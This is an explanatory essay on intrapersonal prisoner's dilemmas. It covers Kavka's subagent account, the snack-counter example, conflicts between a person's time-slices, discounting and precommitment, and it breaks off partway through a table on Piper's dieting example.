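# Kavka's intrapersonal prisoner's dilemma

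## How can one person be in a prisoner's dilemma?

An intrapersonal prisoner's dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma whose players are all parts or stages of one person. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each player has good reason to make a certain choice, but when all of them make it, all of them do worse than if none had. The intrapersonal version is meant to explain how a person can smoke, overeat or fail to save, with nobody else interfering, and end up with a result she ranks below another she could have had.

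In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (1991), the moral and political philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that even a single decision by one person can have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Most later writers instead use "intrapersonal prisoner's dilemma" to mean a conflict between the same person at different times. Both ideas borrow from the game between separate people, which is described first.

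### The game between two people

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou describes the prisoner's dilemma this way in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. Two criminals have robbed a bank. The district attorney can convict both of illegally possessing a firearm, which means two years in prison, but needs more evidence to convict either of armed robbery, which would add ten more. The attorney offers each robber a year off his own sentence if he provides decisive evidence against his partner. Each cares only about his own sentence. In game theory, a robber who stays silent cooperates (with his partner, not with the police) and a robber who gives evidence defects. We can call the robbers Row and Column, after the part of the table that each controls.

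| Years in prison | Column stays silent | Column gives evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Row stays silent | Row 2, Column 2 | Row 12, Column 1 |
| Row gives evidence | Row 1, Column 12 | Row 11, Column 11 |

If Column stays silent, Row serves two years if he also stays silent and one year if he talks. If Column talks, Row serves twelve years if he stays silent and eleven if he talks. Talking saves Row a year either way, so it is his dominant choice, meaning the choice that is better for a player whatever the other players do. Column's position is the same, so both talk and each serve eleven years, though both would prefer the two years they would have served if they had stayed silent. Neither can bring that about alone, because a robber who stays silent while his partner talks serves twelve years instead of eleven.

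A prisoner's dilemma depends on the order in which each player ranks the outcomes, not on the size of the payoffs. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a two-player game is a prisoner's dilemma if each player ranks the outcomes T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation of defecting alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. The argument doesn't compare one player's payoffs with the other's, and neither player has to guess what the other will do, since each needs to know only his own payoffs. This is a large part of why the game can apply within one person, where there is no agreed unit for weighing a concern for health against a liking for sugar.

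The players don't have to be selfish either. Andreou borrows a case from Peter Vanderschraaf in which perfectly selfless angels survive a shipwreck with a single biscuit. Whatever the others do, each angel would rather leave them the whole biscuit than eat any. If all the angels act on that preference, they all starve, though each would have preferred that everybody eat a little. Like the robbers, the angels have conflicting ends, because each wants the *other* angels fed and so no two want quite the same thing. If players need not be selfish, it is easier to imagine a dilemma among players who care a good deal about one another, as a person usually cares about her own future.

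The game is older than the prison story. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game with these payoffs a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists at Stanford.

### Many players, and many rounds

Most cases of interest inside a person involve more than two players, and the usual model for those is the public goods game. Ten people each get a pound and choose whether to keep it or put it in a common pot. The organiser triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten, including those who gave nothing. Someone who gives her pound gets back only 30 pence of the three pounds it becomes. She loses 70 pence by giving, whatever the other nine do, so keeping the pound is her dominant choice. But everyone ends up with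 £3 if all ten give, compared with £1 if all ten keep. A player does best by keeping her pound while the other nine give, which leaves her with £3.70.

In *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, Gold states that a game in which contributions are multiplied by f and split equally among n players is a prisoner's dilemma when 1 < f < n. A player who gives one pound gets back f/n of a pound, which is less than she gave because f is smaller than n, but the group gets f pounds, which is more. Pollution has the same structure, since a driver who leaves the car at home bears all the inconvenience and gets only a tiny share of the benefit from cleaner air.

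Playing the game repeatedly can change what it is rational to do. If the players know which round is the last, they will defect in it. Cooperating in the round before then brings no later benefit, so they will defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If there is always a good enough chance of another round, a player may have reason to cooperate now because she would lose the other's cooperation later if she defected, although it is also possible that both players will always defect.

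### A person as a single ranking

None of this seems to apply to someone choosing alone, because economists and decision theorists usually describe an individual as having one ranking of everything she might choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the two conditions on this ranking. It must be complete, meaning that for any two options, she likes one at least as much as the other. It must also be transitive, meaning that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.

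A ranking of finitely many options that meets both conditions has a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options and equal numbers to equally good ones. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates why by imagining someone who writes her options on lined paper, with better options on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. Completeness ensures that every option has a line, and transitivity ensures that no option needs more than one. She can then give the lines any numbers that increase up the page. Utility in this sense represents an option's place in her ranking, not its pleasure or usefulness. If her preferences among gambles also satisfy some further axioms, the numbers show how far apart the options are as well as their order, much as degrees on a thermometer do for temperatures.

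We can then infer her ranking from her choices, because on this picture she always takes the highest-ranked option available to her. Some economists even say that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. Most philosophers regard a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, but people still ordinarily expect a rational person's choices to match her values. Kavka opens his 1991 paper with this expectation and the related common belief that the theory of individual choice is much more satisfactory than the theory of collective choice.

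A group can have no best option even when each member ranks the options consistently. For example, three voters might rank three options, from best to worst, as C, B, A; B, A, C; and A, C, B. Majority voting then puts B over A, C over B, and A over C. A person with these preferences who started with A would swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to swap C for A, ending up where she began but with less money. Decision theorists call this a money pump and use it to argue that a rational person's preferences must be transitive.

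An individual who fits the standard picture, with one preference ranking and control over every move, cannot be in a prisoner's dilemma by herself. If she ranks mutual cooperation above mutual defection, she will never choose mutual defection, and there is no second player with a different ranking who could force her into it.

Dividing one person into two decision-makers, Row and Column, does not produce a prisoner's dilemma if both rank the outcomes the same way. CD is the outcome in which Row cooperates and Column defects, and the other three outcomes are labeled in the same order. In any prisoner's dilemma, Column prefers CD to CC because Column does better by defecting when Row cooperates. Row prefers DD to CD because Row does better by defecting when Column defects. Both prefer CC to DD. A shared ranking would therefore put DD above CD, CD above CC, and CC above DD, which violates transitivity.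 The proof extends to any number of players. If they switch from cooperation to defection one at a time, each switch leads to an outcome higher on the shared ranking, yet universal defection ranks below universal cooperation.

A theorist can escape this proof either by keeping transitivity and looking for more than one ranking inside the person, or by keeping a single ranking and allowing it to be cyclic. Kavka's case needs more than one ranking, and so does the standard dilemma between a person's present and future selves. Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, often discussed alongside the prisoner's dilemma, depends on cyclic preferences. Andreou is willing to extend the name "prisoner's dilemma" to some cases in which a person's successive selves share all their ends, and she finds cyclic preferences there too, as the proof would lead one to expect.

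### Two places to look for the players

One person may face a prisoner's dilemma within a single decision. A hungry person at a snack counter may rank the options one way for health and another way for taste. Kavka calls each such consideration or value a subagent and treats it as a player with its own ranking of the options. The concern for health need not literally think or bargain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kavka proposed that inner conflicts may sometimes be resolved *as if* rational subagents had played a game against one another. If that game is a prisoner's dilemma, the person can end up with an option that is worse than another on every count she cares about.

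The players can also be the same person at different times. Theorists of dynamic choice, the study of decisions made in sequence, conventionally treat the person at each moment of decision as a separate decision-maker, with the preferences held at that moment. Gold calls these "transient agents", though the more usual term is time-slices. Gold's example is a smoker who, on any given day, would rather be a non-smoker over her lifetime than a smoker. But if she refuses today's cigarette, she loses the pleasure today, while most of the benefit, a lower risk of cancer, goes to her later selves. She would most like to smoke today and stop tomorrow, but tomorrow she will feel the same way about the day after. Refusing today's cigarette is like putting the pound in the pot, with the days of her life in place of the ten contributors. This can happen even if she cares about her future, because giving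 some extra weight to the present, which economists call present bias, can be enough.

The prisoners in Kavka's 1991 paper are subagents within a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they "are not temporal stages" on his interpretation. Kavka also used a slightly different label, titling a short 1993 follow-up *Internal Prisoner's Dilemma Vindicated*. The phrase "intrapersonal prisoner's dilemma" now mostly refers to a dilemma between time-slices of a person, and the 1991 paper is not grounds for crediting that version to Kavka. Andreou writes that the players are "generally assumed to be time slices", and Gold uses the phrase for problems of self-control over time. Ainslie and Monterosso use a related idea when they trace a person's will to a "prisoner's-dilemma-like relationship" among successive motivational states.

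The two versions conflict with different parts of the standard picture of an individual. A time-slice can fit that picture, with a complete and transitive ranking and a choice that reveals it, but tomorrow's ranking will differ from today's. With subagents, the problem arises at a single moment, even in a person whose values never change, because her choice results from a conflict between several rankings and may not reveal any of them.

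The versions also differ in the order of moves. Subagents can move at the same time, like the robbers in their cells. Time-slices move in turn, and a later one usually remembers what the earlier ones did. Gold compares time-slices to two farmers in an example from David Hume, whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could use the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens first will have no reason to return the favour once his own harvest is in, so the other doesn't help him and both lose their crops.

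Strictly speaking, defection is no longer dominant when the players move in turn. The second player can adopt a policy such as "cooperate if the first player did, otherwise defect", and the first player does better by cooperating with someone sure to follow that policy. But once the first player has cooperated, the second gains by defecting, and a first player who foresees this will defect too. Gold accordingly finds only one equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by departing alone), in which the first player defects and the second defects regardless of what the first does. The players reach the same bad result as the robbers, but they do so by predicting each other, which the robbers didn't need to do.

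## What did Kavka argue, and does his case hold up?

Kavka's 1991 paper challenges the assumption that a rational person's choices accurately reflect her values. Kavka notes that this assumption gives social scientists, in principle, a respectable empirical method for measuring what a person values and a single pattern for explaining what she does. If something besides her values also helps determine her choices, the measurement can be wrong even when she knows all the facts.

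### Subagents instead of weights

Musialik and Musialik (2019), in *Multiple Utility Concepts*, reconstruct the argument as part of a review of economic theories in which people pursue more than one kind of value. On their account, Kavka starts from the fact that people judge their options by several criteria. If every criterion ranked the options in the same order, one option would be best overall. Usually, different options are best by different criteria (the cheapest flat is rarely the quietest), which Kavka calls a conflict of values.

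The conventional theory includes all of that, and adds that the person gives each criterion a weight, sums the weighted scores and takes the option with the highest total. Kavka's alternative, the Interacting Subagents account, keeps the separate rankings but does not assume that she always combines them in this way. He proposed that her choice is sometimes the outcome of a game among subagents, each of which maximises the one value behind its own ranking. Her choice then depends on the rules of the game as well as on the rankings, so two people with the same values could choose differently because their inner conflicts take different forms.

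Kavka offered this as a generalisation of the conventional theory, which would still be right about many choices. The prisoner's dilemma is only one of the games subagents might play, but it matters most to his argument because it leads to a choice that no sensible weighing could produce.

### The snack counter

Steven Kuhn's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the account with a hungry person who can buy a scoop of chocolate gelato, a scoop of orange sherbet, a granola bar, or nothing. From best to worst, her health-conscious side ranks them granola bar, sherbet, nothing, gelato. Her taste-conscious side ranks them gelato, sherbet, nothing, granola bar. Each side can insist on its way or accept a compromise, and the two moves together determine what she buys.

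| What she buys | Taste side acquiesces | Taste side insists |
|---|---|---|
| Health side acquiesces | Sherbet | Gelato |
| Health side insists | Granola bar | Nothing |

Each cell holds one result, where the robbers' table had two, because both sides have to live with the same purchase.

If the taste side acquiesces, the health side gets sherbet by acquiescing too and a granola bar, its favourite, by insisting. If the taste side insists, the health side gets gelato by acquiescing and nothing by insisting, and it would rather have nothing than gelato. The health side does better by insisting in both cases, so insisting is its dominant choice.

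The taste side is in the same position. If the health side acquiesces, the taste side gets gelato by insisting and sherbet by acquiescing, and it prefers gelato. If the health side insists, the taste side gets nothing by insisting and a granola bar by acquiescing, and it prefers nothing. So both sides insist and she eats nothing, although both prefer sherbet to nothing.

If she weighed the two sides against each other, she would never choose to buy nothing. For example, each side's options could get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from best to worst, with weight w on the health side and 1 − w on the taste side. The granola bar then scores 3w, gelato scores 3(1 − w), sherbet scores 2 and buying nothing scores 1. She buys the granola bar if w is above two thirds, gelato if it is below one third, and sherbet if it is in between. Different points in the same order would move these boundaries, and could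 even mean she never buys sherbet, but she still wouldn't choose to buy nothing, because sherbet has more points on both sides and so a higher total under any positive weights.

Neither side of her prefers nothing to sherbet, so an economist who inferred that preference from seeing her leave empty-handed would be wrong. Kavka wanted to show this gap between choice and value. Kuhn quotes him as saying that such a story might give "a psychologically plausible picture of how internal conflict can lead to suboptimal action". Her choice reflects partly her values and partly what Kavka calls "the structure of inner conflict".

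People have long explained inconsistent behaviour by dividing the mind. Spurrett mentions reason and passion, demonic stowaways and split personalities in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* In many such accounts, the person does what her stronger part favours and changes course when another part becomes stronger. If the taste side overpowers the health side, for example, the taste side wins and she eats gelato, the best snack by the standard of taste. In Kavka's dilemma neither side wins, and he needs a game to explain how that could happen.

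### Can a consideration play a game?

Within two years, Moreh (1993) questioned the idea in *Are There Internal Prisoner's Dilemmas?*, a five-page comment. Kavka defended it in the same issue of *Economics and Philosophy* with *Internal Prisoner's Dilemma Vindicated*.

A concern for health can't choose a strategy, but Kavka's *as if* doesn't require it to. In the snack case, it is enough that each concern affects what she does without planning, bargaining or adjusting to the overall result. Perhaps the thought of calories puts her off the gelato, the thought of chewing through a granola bar puts her off that, and her train arrives before she has considered the sherbet.

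The prisoner's dilemma is unusually easy to attribute to parts of a person because each player has a dominant choice. A side that insists out of habit therefore acts exactly as a rational player would, without predicting what the other side will do or even registering that it exists. But if habit is enough, the game explains less. The two habits account for what she did, and the table shows why the result is bad by both standards.

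The doubt is more serious for a suggestion Martin Peterson made in 2015. Strangers who play a prisoner's dilemma once, or who play repeatedly without knowing whom they have met before, can't reward one another for past cooperation. According to Kuhn, Peterson thought that some of these apparently one-off games are really repeated, because the same subagents make the decision each time. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium.

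This would explain why people with mixed feelings about food generally manage to buy some at the snack counter. Suppose each side acquiesces until the other insists, then insists on every later visit. With the points used above, a side that keeps acquiescing gets 2 on every visit, while a side that insists today gets 3 now and 1 on each later visit. Acquiescing is at least as good if, after each visit, the chance of another is at least one half. At exactly one half, both policies have an expected total of 4.

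To follow that policy, a side must remember what the other side did and take into account what will happen on later visits. A side that insists out of habit needs neither ability. So the version of the account that best explains successful compromise also requires the most of the subagents, and it isn't obvious that a subagent such as a taste for gelato can remember anything. Kuhn leaves open whether Peterson's idea is plausible for individuals. He finds it more suggestive for corporations and governments, where the subagents are departments and factions whose conflicts the public can often see.

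Some biologists have proposed that people contain subagents, fairly literally. A gene that a woman inherited from her father has no stake in her mother's children by another man, while a gene from her mother has an even chance of being present in each of them. The two genes' evolutionary interests therefore conflict over how much she should sacrifice for such a half-sibling. Robert Trivers has said that people "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self", often in conflict. Spurrett accepts that genes conflict but denies that it follows that people are inconsistent. He also thinks genetic conflict is unlikely to produce agents within the mind that represent each parent's genes, though he finds it plausible that conflicting genes could exploit the brain's division of labour and turn some of its subsystems into proxies. Even if they do, those proxies would serve genetic interests, whereas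 Kavka's subagents stand for things a person values, such as health and taste.

### Why doesn't she just buy the sherbet?

Neither robber in the original story can secure the two-year sentence alone, because each controls only his own testimony, whereas the person at the counter controls the whole purchase. The sherbet is for sale, and she can presumably notice that she prefers it to buying nothing on both counts. If she can act on that, there is no dilemma. Kavka's case therefore requires that nothing in her can impose the compromise, or that whatever can impose it sometimes fails to do so. This seems to me the hardest requirement to meet.

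*Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* (2016) offers a rival view. It distinguishes an impulsive system from an executive one but places both under the ultimate control of a "Reflective Mind", which decides between their competing interests. The Reflective Mind may feel the conflict, yet "it is a single person". On this view, someone who goes hungry when she could have had sherbet has made an ordinary mistake, which can be explained without a second player.

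Being in charge doesn't guarantee a good result, however. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models the brain as an organisation whose coordinator divides limited resources among competing systems that perform different tasks. Each system has private information about how much it needs, so the coordinator can't simply check their demands and could easily strike a poor balance. The snack case requires less information, because she needs to know only that each side ranks sherbet above nothing, not by how much. Ignorance is a more convincing excuse in, for example, a choice between careers, where a person may not know whether an intermediate option is better by each of her standards.

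Evolution would not necessarily have eliminated this kind of conflict, even though a brain in conflict with itself seems worse than one that decides smoothly. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) mathematically analysed decision-making structures, assuming that the whole system has a single purpose and is constrained by natural physiological limits. They found that the best possible system under those limits can include "selfish" agents that conflict with one another. Natural selection can therefore produce internal conflict even if it acts only on the whole system and never favours one part over another.

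In *The Evolution of Self-Control in the Brain*, Jimenez-Gomez (2023) reaches a related conclusion with a principal-agent model, which economists use for cases such as an employer whose staff know things the employer doesn't. The agents are System 1 (automatic mental processes) and System 2 (deliberate thought). System 2 has private information, but its utility can't depend on everything that matters. The principal can get arbitrarily close to the best outcome by biasing System 2's utility, which creates a conflict, and limiting its self-control.

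These models answer the objection that a well-designed brain would have no conflicting parts, but they help less with the sherbet example. "Optimal" describes how well the design serves its purpose overall, and in Jimenez-Gomez's model the design leads people to act against their own self-interest. Kavka needs a choice that is worse by every standard the person herself applies to it. A good design might allow a few such choices if preventing them would do more harm than the choices themselves, but neither result implies that a good design would allow them, or that health and taste are among the agents in conflict.

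### Where do the payoffs come from?

Musialik and Musialik find Kavka's account attractive mainly because it handles incommensurable values, which have no common scale. Suppose a person ranks A above B on one value and B above A on another, and the two values are incommensurable. A theorist who gives the values weights puts them on a common scale, which contradicts that assumption. Amartya Sen's suggestion that people also rank their rankings meets a similar objection, because the higher ranking then decides every choice and leaves the person with a single ranking. Howard Margolis divided a person into a self concerned with private interests and a self concerned with the group, but he had the person spend on each until the marginal utilities were equal, which also requires a common scale. Amitai Etzioni kept pleasure and moral commitment separate and said that people balance them, but he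 didn't explain how.

Since a game needs no common scale, Musialik and Musialik conclude that Kavka solved the problem of how to choose among values that nobody can compare, probably without realising it. He did show how such a choice could come about, but the person may still choose badly, as she plainly does in the prisoner's dilemma.

They also complain that a theory of consumer choice can't rest on payoff tables the theorist makes up for each case. A satisfactory theory would derive the table from what each subagent wants. They suggest borrowing Margolis's idea that purchases are "internally public," meaning that one person consumes everything her subagents choose, so each subagent's choice affects the others. Each cell of the table would then contain the combined bundle, and each subagent would rank the bundles by its own standard. Until someone works this out, they consider Kavka's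 idea promising but no substitute for the standard theory.

The snack example is a prisoner's dilemma only because of how its table ranks the outcomes. The taste side prefers going hungry to eating a granola bar, which is odd in someone who came to the counter because she was hungry. If that side preferred the granola bar to nothing, it would do better to acquiesce whenever the health side insisted. The health side would still insist, so she would eat the granola bar and there would be no dilemma. If the health side also preferred gelato to nothing, the game would become chicken, in which each player wants to hold out but would rather give way than have both hold out. Chicken has two stable outcomes, here gelato and the granola bar, and the rankings alone don't determine which she buys. So a game among incommensurable values may not single out a choice either.

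The result of a standoff matters too. Someone who can't make up her mind at a snack counter buys nothing. But if an employee can't decide between a cautious pension fund and a risky one, her employer may put her in a mixed fund by default. If that fund is an acceptable compromise between her caution and her ambition, her indecision does no harm.

She might instead have left the counter empty-handed to save money. Taking the gelato and the granola bar off the menu would test this. If she was saving money, she will still buy nothing. If Kavka's account is right, her two sides will have nothing left to fight over, so she will buy the sherbet, then buy nothing again once the other snacks return. A fixed ranking can't produce that reversal, because if she ranks sherbet above nothing, she might switch to one of the added snacks, but she can't go back to buying nothing. The reversal still wouldn't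 prove that subagents were responsible, since choosing from a longer menu might have been more trouble than a snack was worth.

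## When does a person defect against their future selves?

Kavka's subagents settle a single purchase between them, so it is hard to see why the person doesn't simply buy the sherbet. Defection is easier to explain between time-slices. A person can plan on Monday to save on Friday, but she can't do the saving until Friday, when she may no longer want to.

### From broken plans to a dilemma

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) asked whether someone who chooses the best spending plan for her whole future will follow it if she is free to reconsider. He concluded that she generally won't, even if her means and desires turn out exactly as she expected. Economists now call a person's preferences dynamically inconsistent if she will later prefer to abandon the plan she prefers now, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

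Strotz traced the problem to discounting that depends on how far away an event is. A person might give special weight to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, or little weight because it is months away. The date is fixed, but it gets closer every day, so the weight that depends on distance can change. He concluded that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and compared her to a family of brothers in which the oldest divides each year's income from an estate, then dies and leaves the next division to the next oldest.

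Elster (1985), in *Weakness of Will and the Free-Rider Problem*, compares this conflict to the free-rider problem, in which someone enjoys a shared good without helping to provide it. In Andreou's example, she wants a comfortable retirement, which requires her to save small amounts often while she is young. Today she has a little money she could save or spend. If most of her future selves save, she will be comfortable without today's contribution, and if few of them do, today's contribution won't be enough to make her comfortable. So she prefers to spend the money either way, even though she would always rather all her selves saved a little than none did.

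Andreou argues that she can care less about the distant future and still want next year's self to give something up for the retired one. Discounting the future doesn't mean favouring every earlier benefit, however small, over every later one, however large. Someone who discounts quite heavily can still want her nearer selves to give up small luxuries so that her older self can afford necessities.

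### Ten days of saving

In an invented example, a person can spend or save on each of ten days. If she saves, she gives up 1 that day and adds 1.5 to a fund that she will enjoy after day ten. Each time-slice gives full weight to its own day and half weight to everything later, which is a simple form of strong present bias.

Saving today is worth −1 + 0.75 = −0.25 to today's time-slice, whatever she does on the other nine days, so spending is her dominant choice every day. If she spends every day, the fund is empty and each time-slice gets 0.

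Now suppose she saves every day. The fund reaches 15, which is worth 7.5 at half weight. On day *k* she subtracts 1 for that day's saving and 0.5 for each of the 10 − *k* days still to come, which leaves 1.5 + 0.5*k*. She no longer counts what she gave up on earlier days. Saving every day is worth 2 on day one and 6.5 on day ten. All ten time-slices prefer saving every day to an empty fund, yet each does better by spending, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

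Her view of any particular day's saving depends on when she is asked:

| Saving on day five | Judged on days one to four | Judged on day five |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| The 1.5 added to the fund | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Total | +0.25 | −0.25 |

On day one her favourite plan is to spend today and save on the other nine days, which is worth 9 × 0.25 = 2.25. On day two she prefers to spend that day and save on the remaining eight. She can repeat this until the days run out, each time sincerely intending to start saving tomorrow. Strotz quotes a common resolution of this kind, "I resolve, starting next . . ."

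The dilemma arises whenever she gives later days between one sixth and two thirds of today's weight, not only when she gives them half. Above two thirds, saving today is worth the cost, so she saves. Below one sixth, she would rather, on day one, never save than save every day, so the time-slices no longer agree that universal saving is the better outcome. Even then, she would like to start saving tomorrow and will change her mind when tomorrow comes, so dynamic inconsistency can occur without a prisoner's dilemma.

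### Why a constant discount rate is harmless

Impatience alone doesn't produce the reversal. Suppose instead that she values each day at 90 per cent of the day before and will enjoy the fund on day eleven. If she saves on day eight, she waits three days for the 1.5, so it is worth about 1.09 to her on day eight, more than the 1 she gives up. If she saves on day seven, she waits four days, and the 1.5 is worth about 0.98 to her that day, less than the 1 she gives up. She will therefore spend for seven days and save for three.

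On day one she agrees with all of this. She discounts both the loss and the gain from saving on day eight by the same seven extra days, so whichever is larger on day eight is also larger on day one, and her plan matches her later preferences.

She can't be in the ten-day dilemma either. Spending is dominant even on day ten, when the wait is only one day, only if she values each day at less than two thirds of the day before. But then she also counts each day's saving as a loss when she judges it in advance, so on day one she prefers the empty fund to the full one.

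Strotz proved that, in his model, a person who keeps reconsidering her earlier plans will confirm them only if λ(*t*) = *k*ᵗ for some constant *k*, where λ(*t*) is the weight she gives to something a time *t* away from the present. He called this the harmony case. In this case, someone deciding in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 gives the two years the same relative weights that she will give them in 1957, so she has no reason to revise the division.

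The evidence suggests that people don't discount this way. In *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, the psychiatrist Ainslie (2009) argues that people and other animals discount delayed rewards hyperbolically. A reward's undelayed value is divided by the sum of a constant and the delay multiplied by an impatience factor. If the constant and the impatience factor are both 1 and the delay is in days, ten pounds now is worth 10 and fifteen pounds in two days is worth 15 ÷ 3 = 5, so a person takes the ten. Ten days earlier, the same sums were worth about 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91 and 15 ÷ 13 = 1.15, so she would have chosen to wait for the fifteen.

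### A dilemma without impatience

The philosopher Orri Stefánsson argues that time-slices can also conflict because of an attitude to risk. He starts with a story the economist Paul Samuelson told in 1963 about a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such gambles together. The bundle has an expected gain of $5,000 and about a 0.04 per cent chance of losing money.

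Suppose somebody offers him the hundred gambles one at a time, he learns each result before the next offer, and he would refuse a single gamble whatever he had won or lost so far. The last offer is a single gamble, so he would refuse it. At the ninety-ninth offer he foresees that refusal, so he is again deciding about a single gamble, and he would refuse that too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier offer. He therefore takes none of the gambles, though he would have preferred to take all hundred.

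The reversal happens because an extra gamble looks good to the colleague as part of a large bundle but bad by itself. His attitude to risk never changes, and he need not favour the present. The payoffs also differ from those in the saving example, where spending was dominant for everyone. Stefánsson finds a prisoner's dilemma only for the later time-slices. At the first offer, the colleague refuses because he can't count on accepting enough of the later ones. He would accept if he could.

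The force of the case depends on whether the colleague's preferences are rational to begin with. Samuelson showed that they conflict with expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. A defender of that theory can say that the colleague should change his attitude to risk, which would remove the conflict. Stefánsson considers the preferences permissible and the outcome a tragedy rather than a mistake.

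### What the order of moves changes

On day five of the saving example, she can't undo what she did on day four, but she can see it and respond to it. Suppose her policy is to save as long as she has never missed a day, and otherwise to spend. If she spent on day one, she would gain 0.25 but lose nine later savings, each worth 0.25 to her on day one. She would therefore save if she could rely on herself to follow the policy.

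On day ten she has no later savings to protect, so she spends. On day nine she knows she will do this, so saving that day protects nothing either. The same reasoning removes her reason to save on every earlier day, back to day one. Elster notes that this happens to cooperation in any repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

A deadline doesn't always have this effect. Gold (2021) says in *Guard against temptation* that temptation often resembles a game in which the group gets nothing unless enough members contribute. For example, passing an exam takes a minimum number of hours of study, and falling a few hours short may be as useless as not studying at all.

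Suppose instead that the fund pays 12 if she saves on at least eight of the ten days and nothing otherwise. She spends on the first two days, because she can still reach eight without them. On day three she has to save on every remaining day. This is worth 1.5 to her, which is 6 for the fund minus 1 for today and 3.5 for the seven days to come, whereas spending again would leave her with nothing. So she saves every day until the end. She puts off the effort for as long as possible but reaches her goal despite her present bias.

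This good outcome requires her to know exactly how much is enough. A student seldom knows this, and for Andreou's saver, no single small deposit makes the difference between a comfortable retirement and a poor one.

A goal of this kind can also fail because the person distrusts her future selves. Suppose she gives later days their full weight, and the fund pays 15 only if she saves on all ten days. Saving every day would leave her 5 better off, and she has no reason to spend on any day if she expects to save on the others. But if she is sure on day one that she will fail to save on some later day, saving today seems pointless, so she spends. She can then no longer reach the goal, and she never finds out whether she would have kept saving.

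### Each choice as a precedent

People rarely know which chance to save, drink or diet will be their last. Suppose the saving example has no known final day, and each saving returns 1.5 at some later time. Spending today still gains the saver 0.25, and each later saving is still worth 0.25 to her in advance. She does better to save today if a lapse would make her miss more than one later saving on average. If a single lapse would end her saving for good, this condition holds as long as each day has a better than one-half chance of being followed by another.

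According to Ainslie, one lapse can lead to others because a person treats her current choice as a test case. She can't observe her future conduct, so she predicts it from what she does now. A piece of chocolate won't detectably change a dieter's weight, but if she eats it, she loses the expectation that she will stick to her diet. On this account, willpower is the extra motivation that comes from having the whole series of later rewards at stake in one decision.

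The account rests on two assumptions. The first is that people are more patient when they choose for a whole series at once. On day one, the person in the saving example would rather spend than save that day, but she would choose ten days of saving over none if those were the only options. Ainslie cites an experiment by Kirby and Guastello in which students chose between a smaller amount immediately and a larger amount a week later. Students who chose each week for five weeks took the smaller amount much more often than students who had to make all five choices in the first week. The result held for both money and pizza, and rats choosing amounts of sugar water showed the same pattern.

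Second, a person's perception of a choice as a precedent must be enough to tie the series together when nobody else does. The evidence for this is thinner. Students became moderately more patient when Kirby and Guastello suggested to them that each week's choice predicted the later ones. Ainslie concedes that the idea is hard to test directly in experiments, and he relies partly on thought experiments.

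The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that a choice can be evidence about later choices without affecting them. If the dieter was going to give in next week anyway, eating the chocolate now is only evidence that she will. Refusing it wouldn't make her any more likely to hold out, and it seems irrational to give up a pleasure just to avoid evidence that she will give in.

Ainslie replies that her forecast helps determine what she does. If she expects to keep her diet, then next week she will have something to lose by breaking it. If she no longer expects to keep it, the only harm in eating cake next week will be its small effect on her weight. He calls this process recursive because her prediction affects the choices it predicts. The reply seems right for someone who is unsure of herself, but it doesn't answer Bratman's objection for someone who already knows what she will do next week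 regardless of what she eats today.

After a lapse, she also has a motive to decide that it didn't count, because she would still prefer to save from tomorrow onwards. If she can always do that, the threat of losing her later savings won't deter her from lapsing. *On Defecting On Yourself*, a forum post about Ainslie's theory, gives the opposite example of a lapse that is hard to excuse. A drinker who has wasted the fresh start of a new year can hardly believe that he will stop on an ordinary Tuesday. A clear line makes a lapse harder to explain away, but a person who relies on one may have to give up harmless exceptions. Gold points out that the best plan for a life might well include some of them.

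### Binding oneself and keeping a resolution

Strotz described two responses for someone who foresees that she will abandon her plans. One is consistent planning, in which she picks the best plan that she will actually follow. This doesn't help in the ten-day example, because she won't follow any plan that includes saving. The other is precommitment, in which she removes or penalises a future option so that she won't take it. On day one, a device that forced her to save on the other nine days would be worth up to 2.25 to her.

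Strotz committed himself in advance by having his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although being paid sooner would have earned him interest. Pigeons can learn a simple form of this. Ainslie gave pigeons a red key that brought a smaller, sooner reward if they pecked it and a larger, later one if they didn't. Some learned to peck a green key beforehand that did nothing except stop the red key from appearing.

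Strotz thought people would precommit far more often if they were certain of their future tastes and opportunities, but uncertainty gives them a reason to keep their options open. Andreou adds that suitable commitment devices can be hard to find or arrange, so a person may put off setting one up just as she puts off the task. Her failure to precommit therefore doesn't prove that she never cared about the task.

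Precommitment can also be unpleasant. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, the philosopher Adrian Piper imagines Irene, who decides to diet but knows that she will later want to give up. She could have a dentist wire her jaw shut. Piper scores the three outcomes for the earlier and the later Irene, with higher numbers for better outcomes:

| | Stick to diet | Wire jaw shut | Abandon diet |
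|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Irene | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Later Irene | 3 | 1 | 5 |

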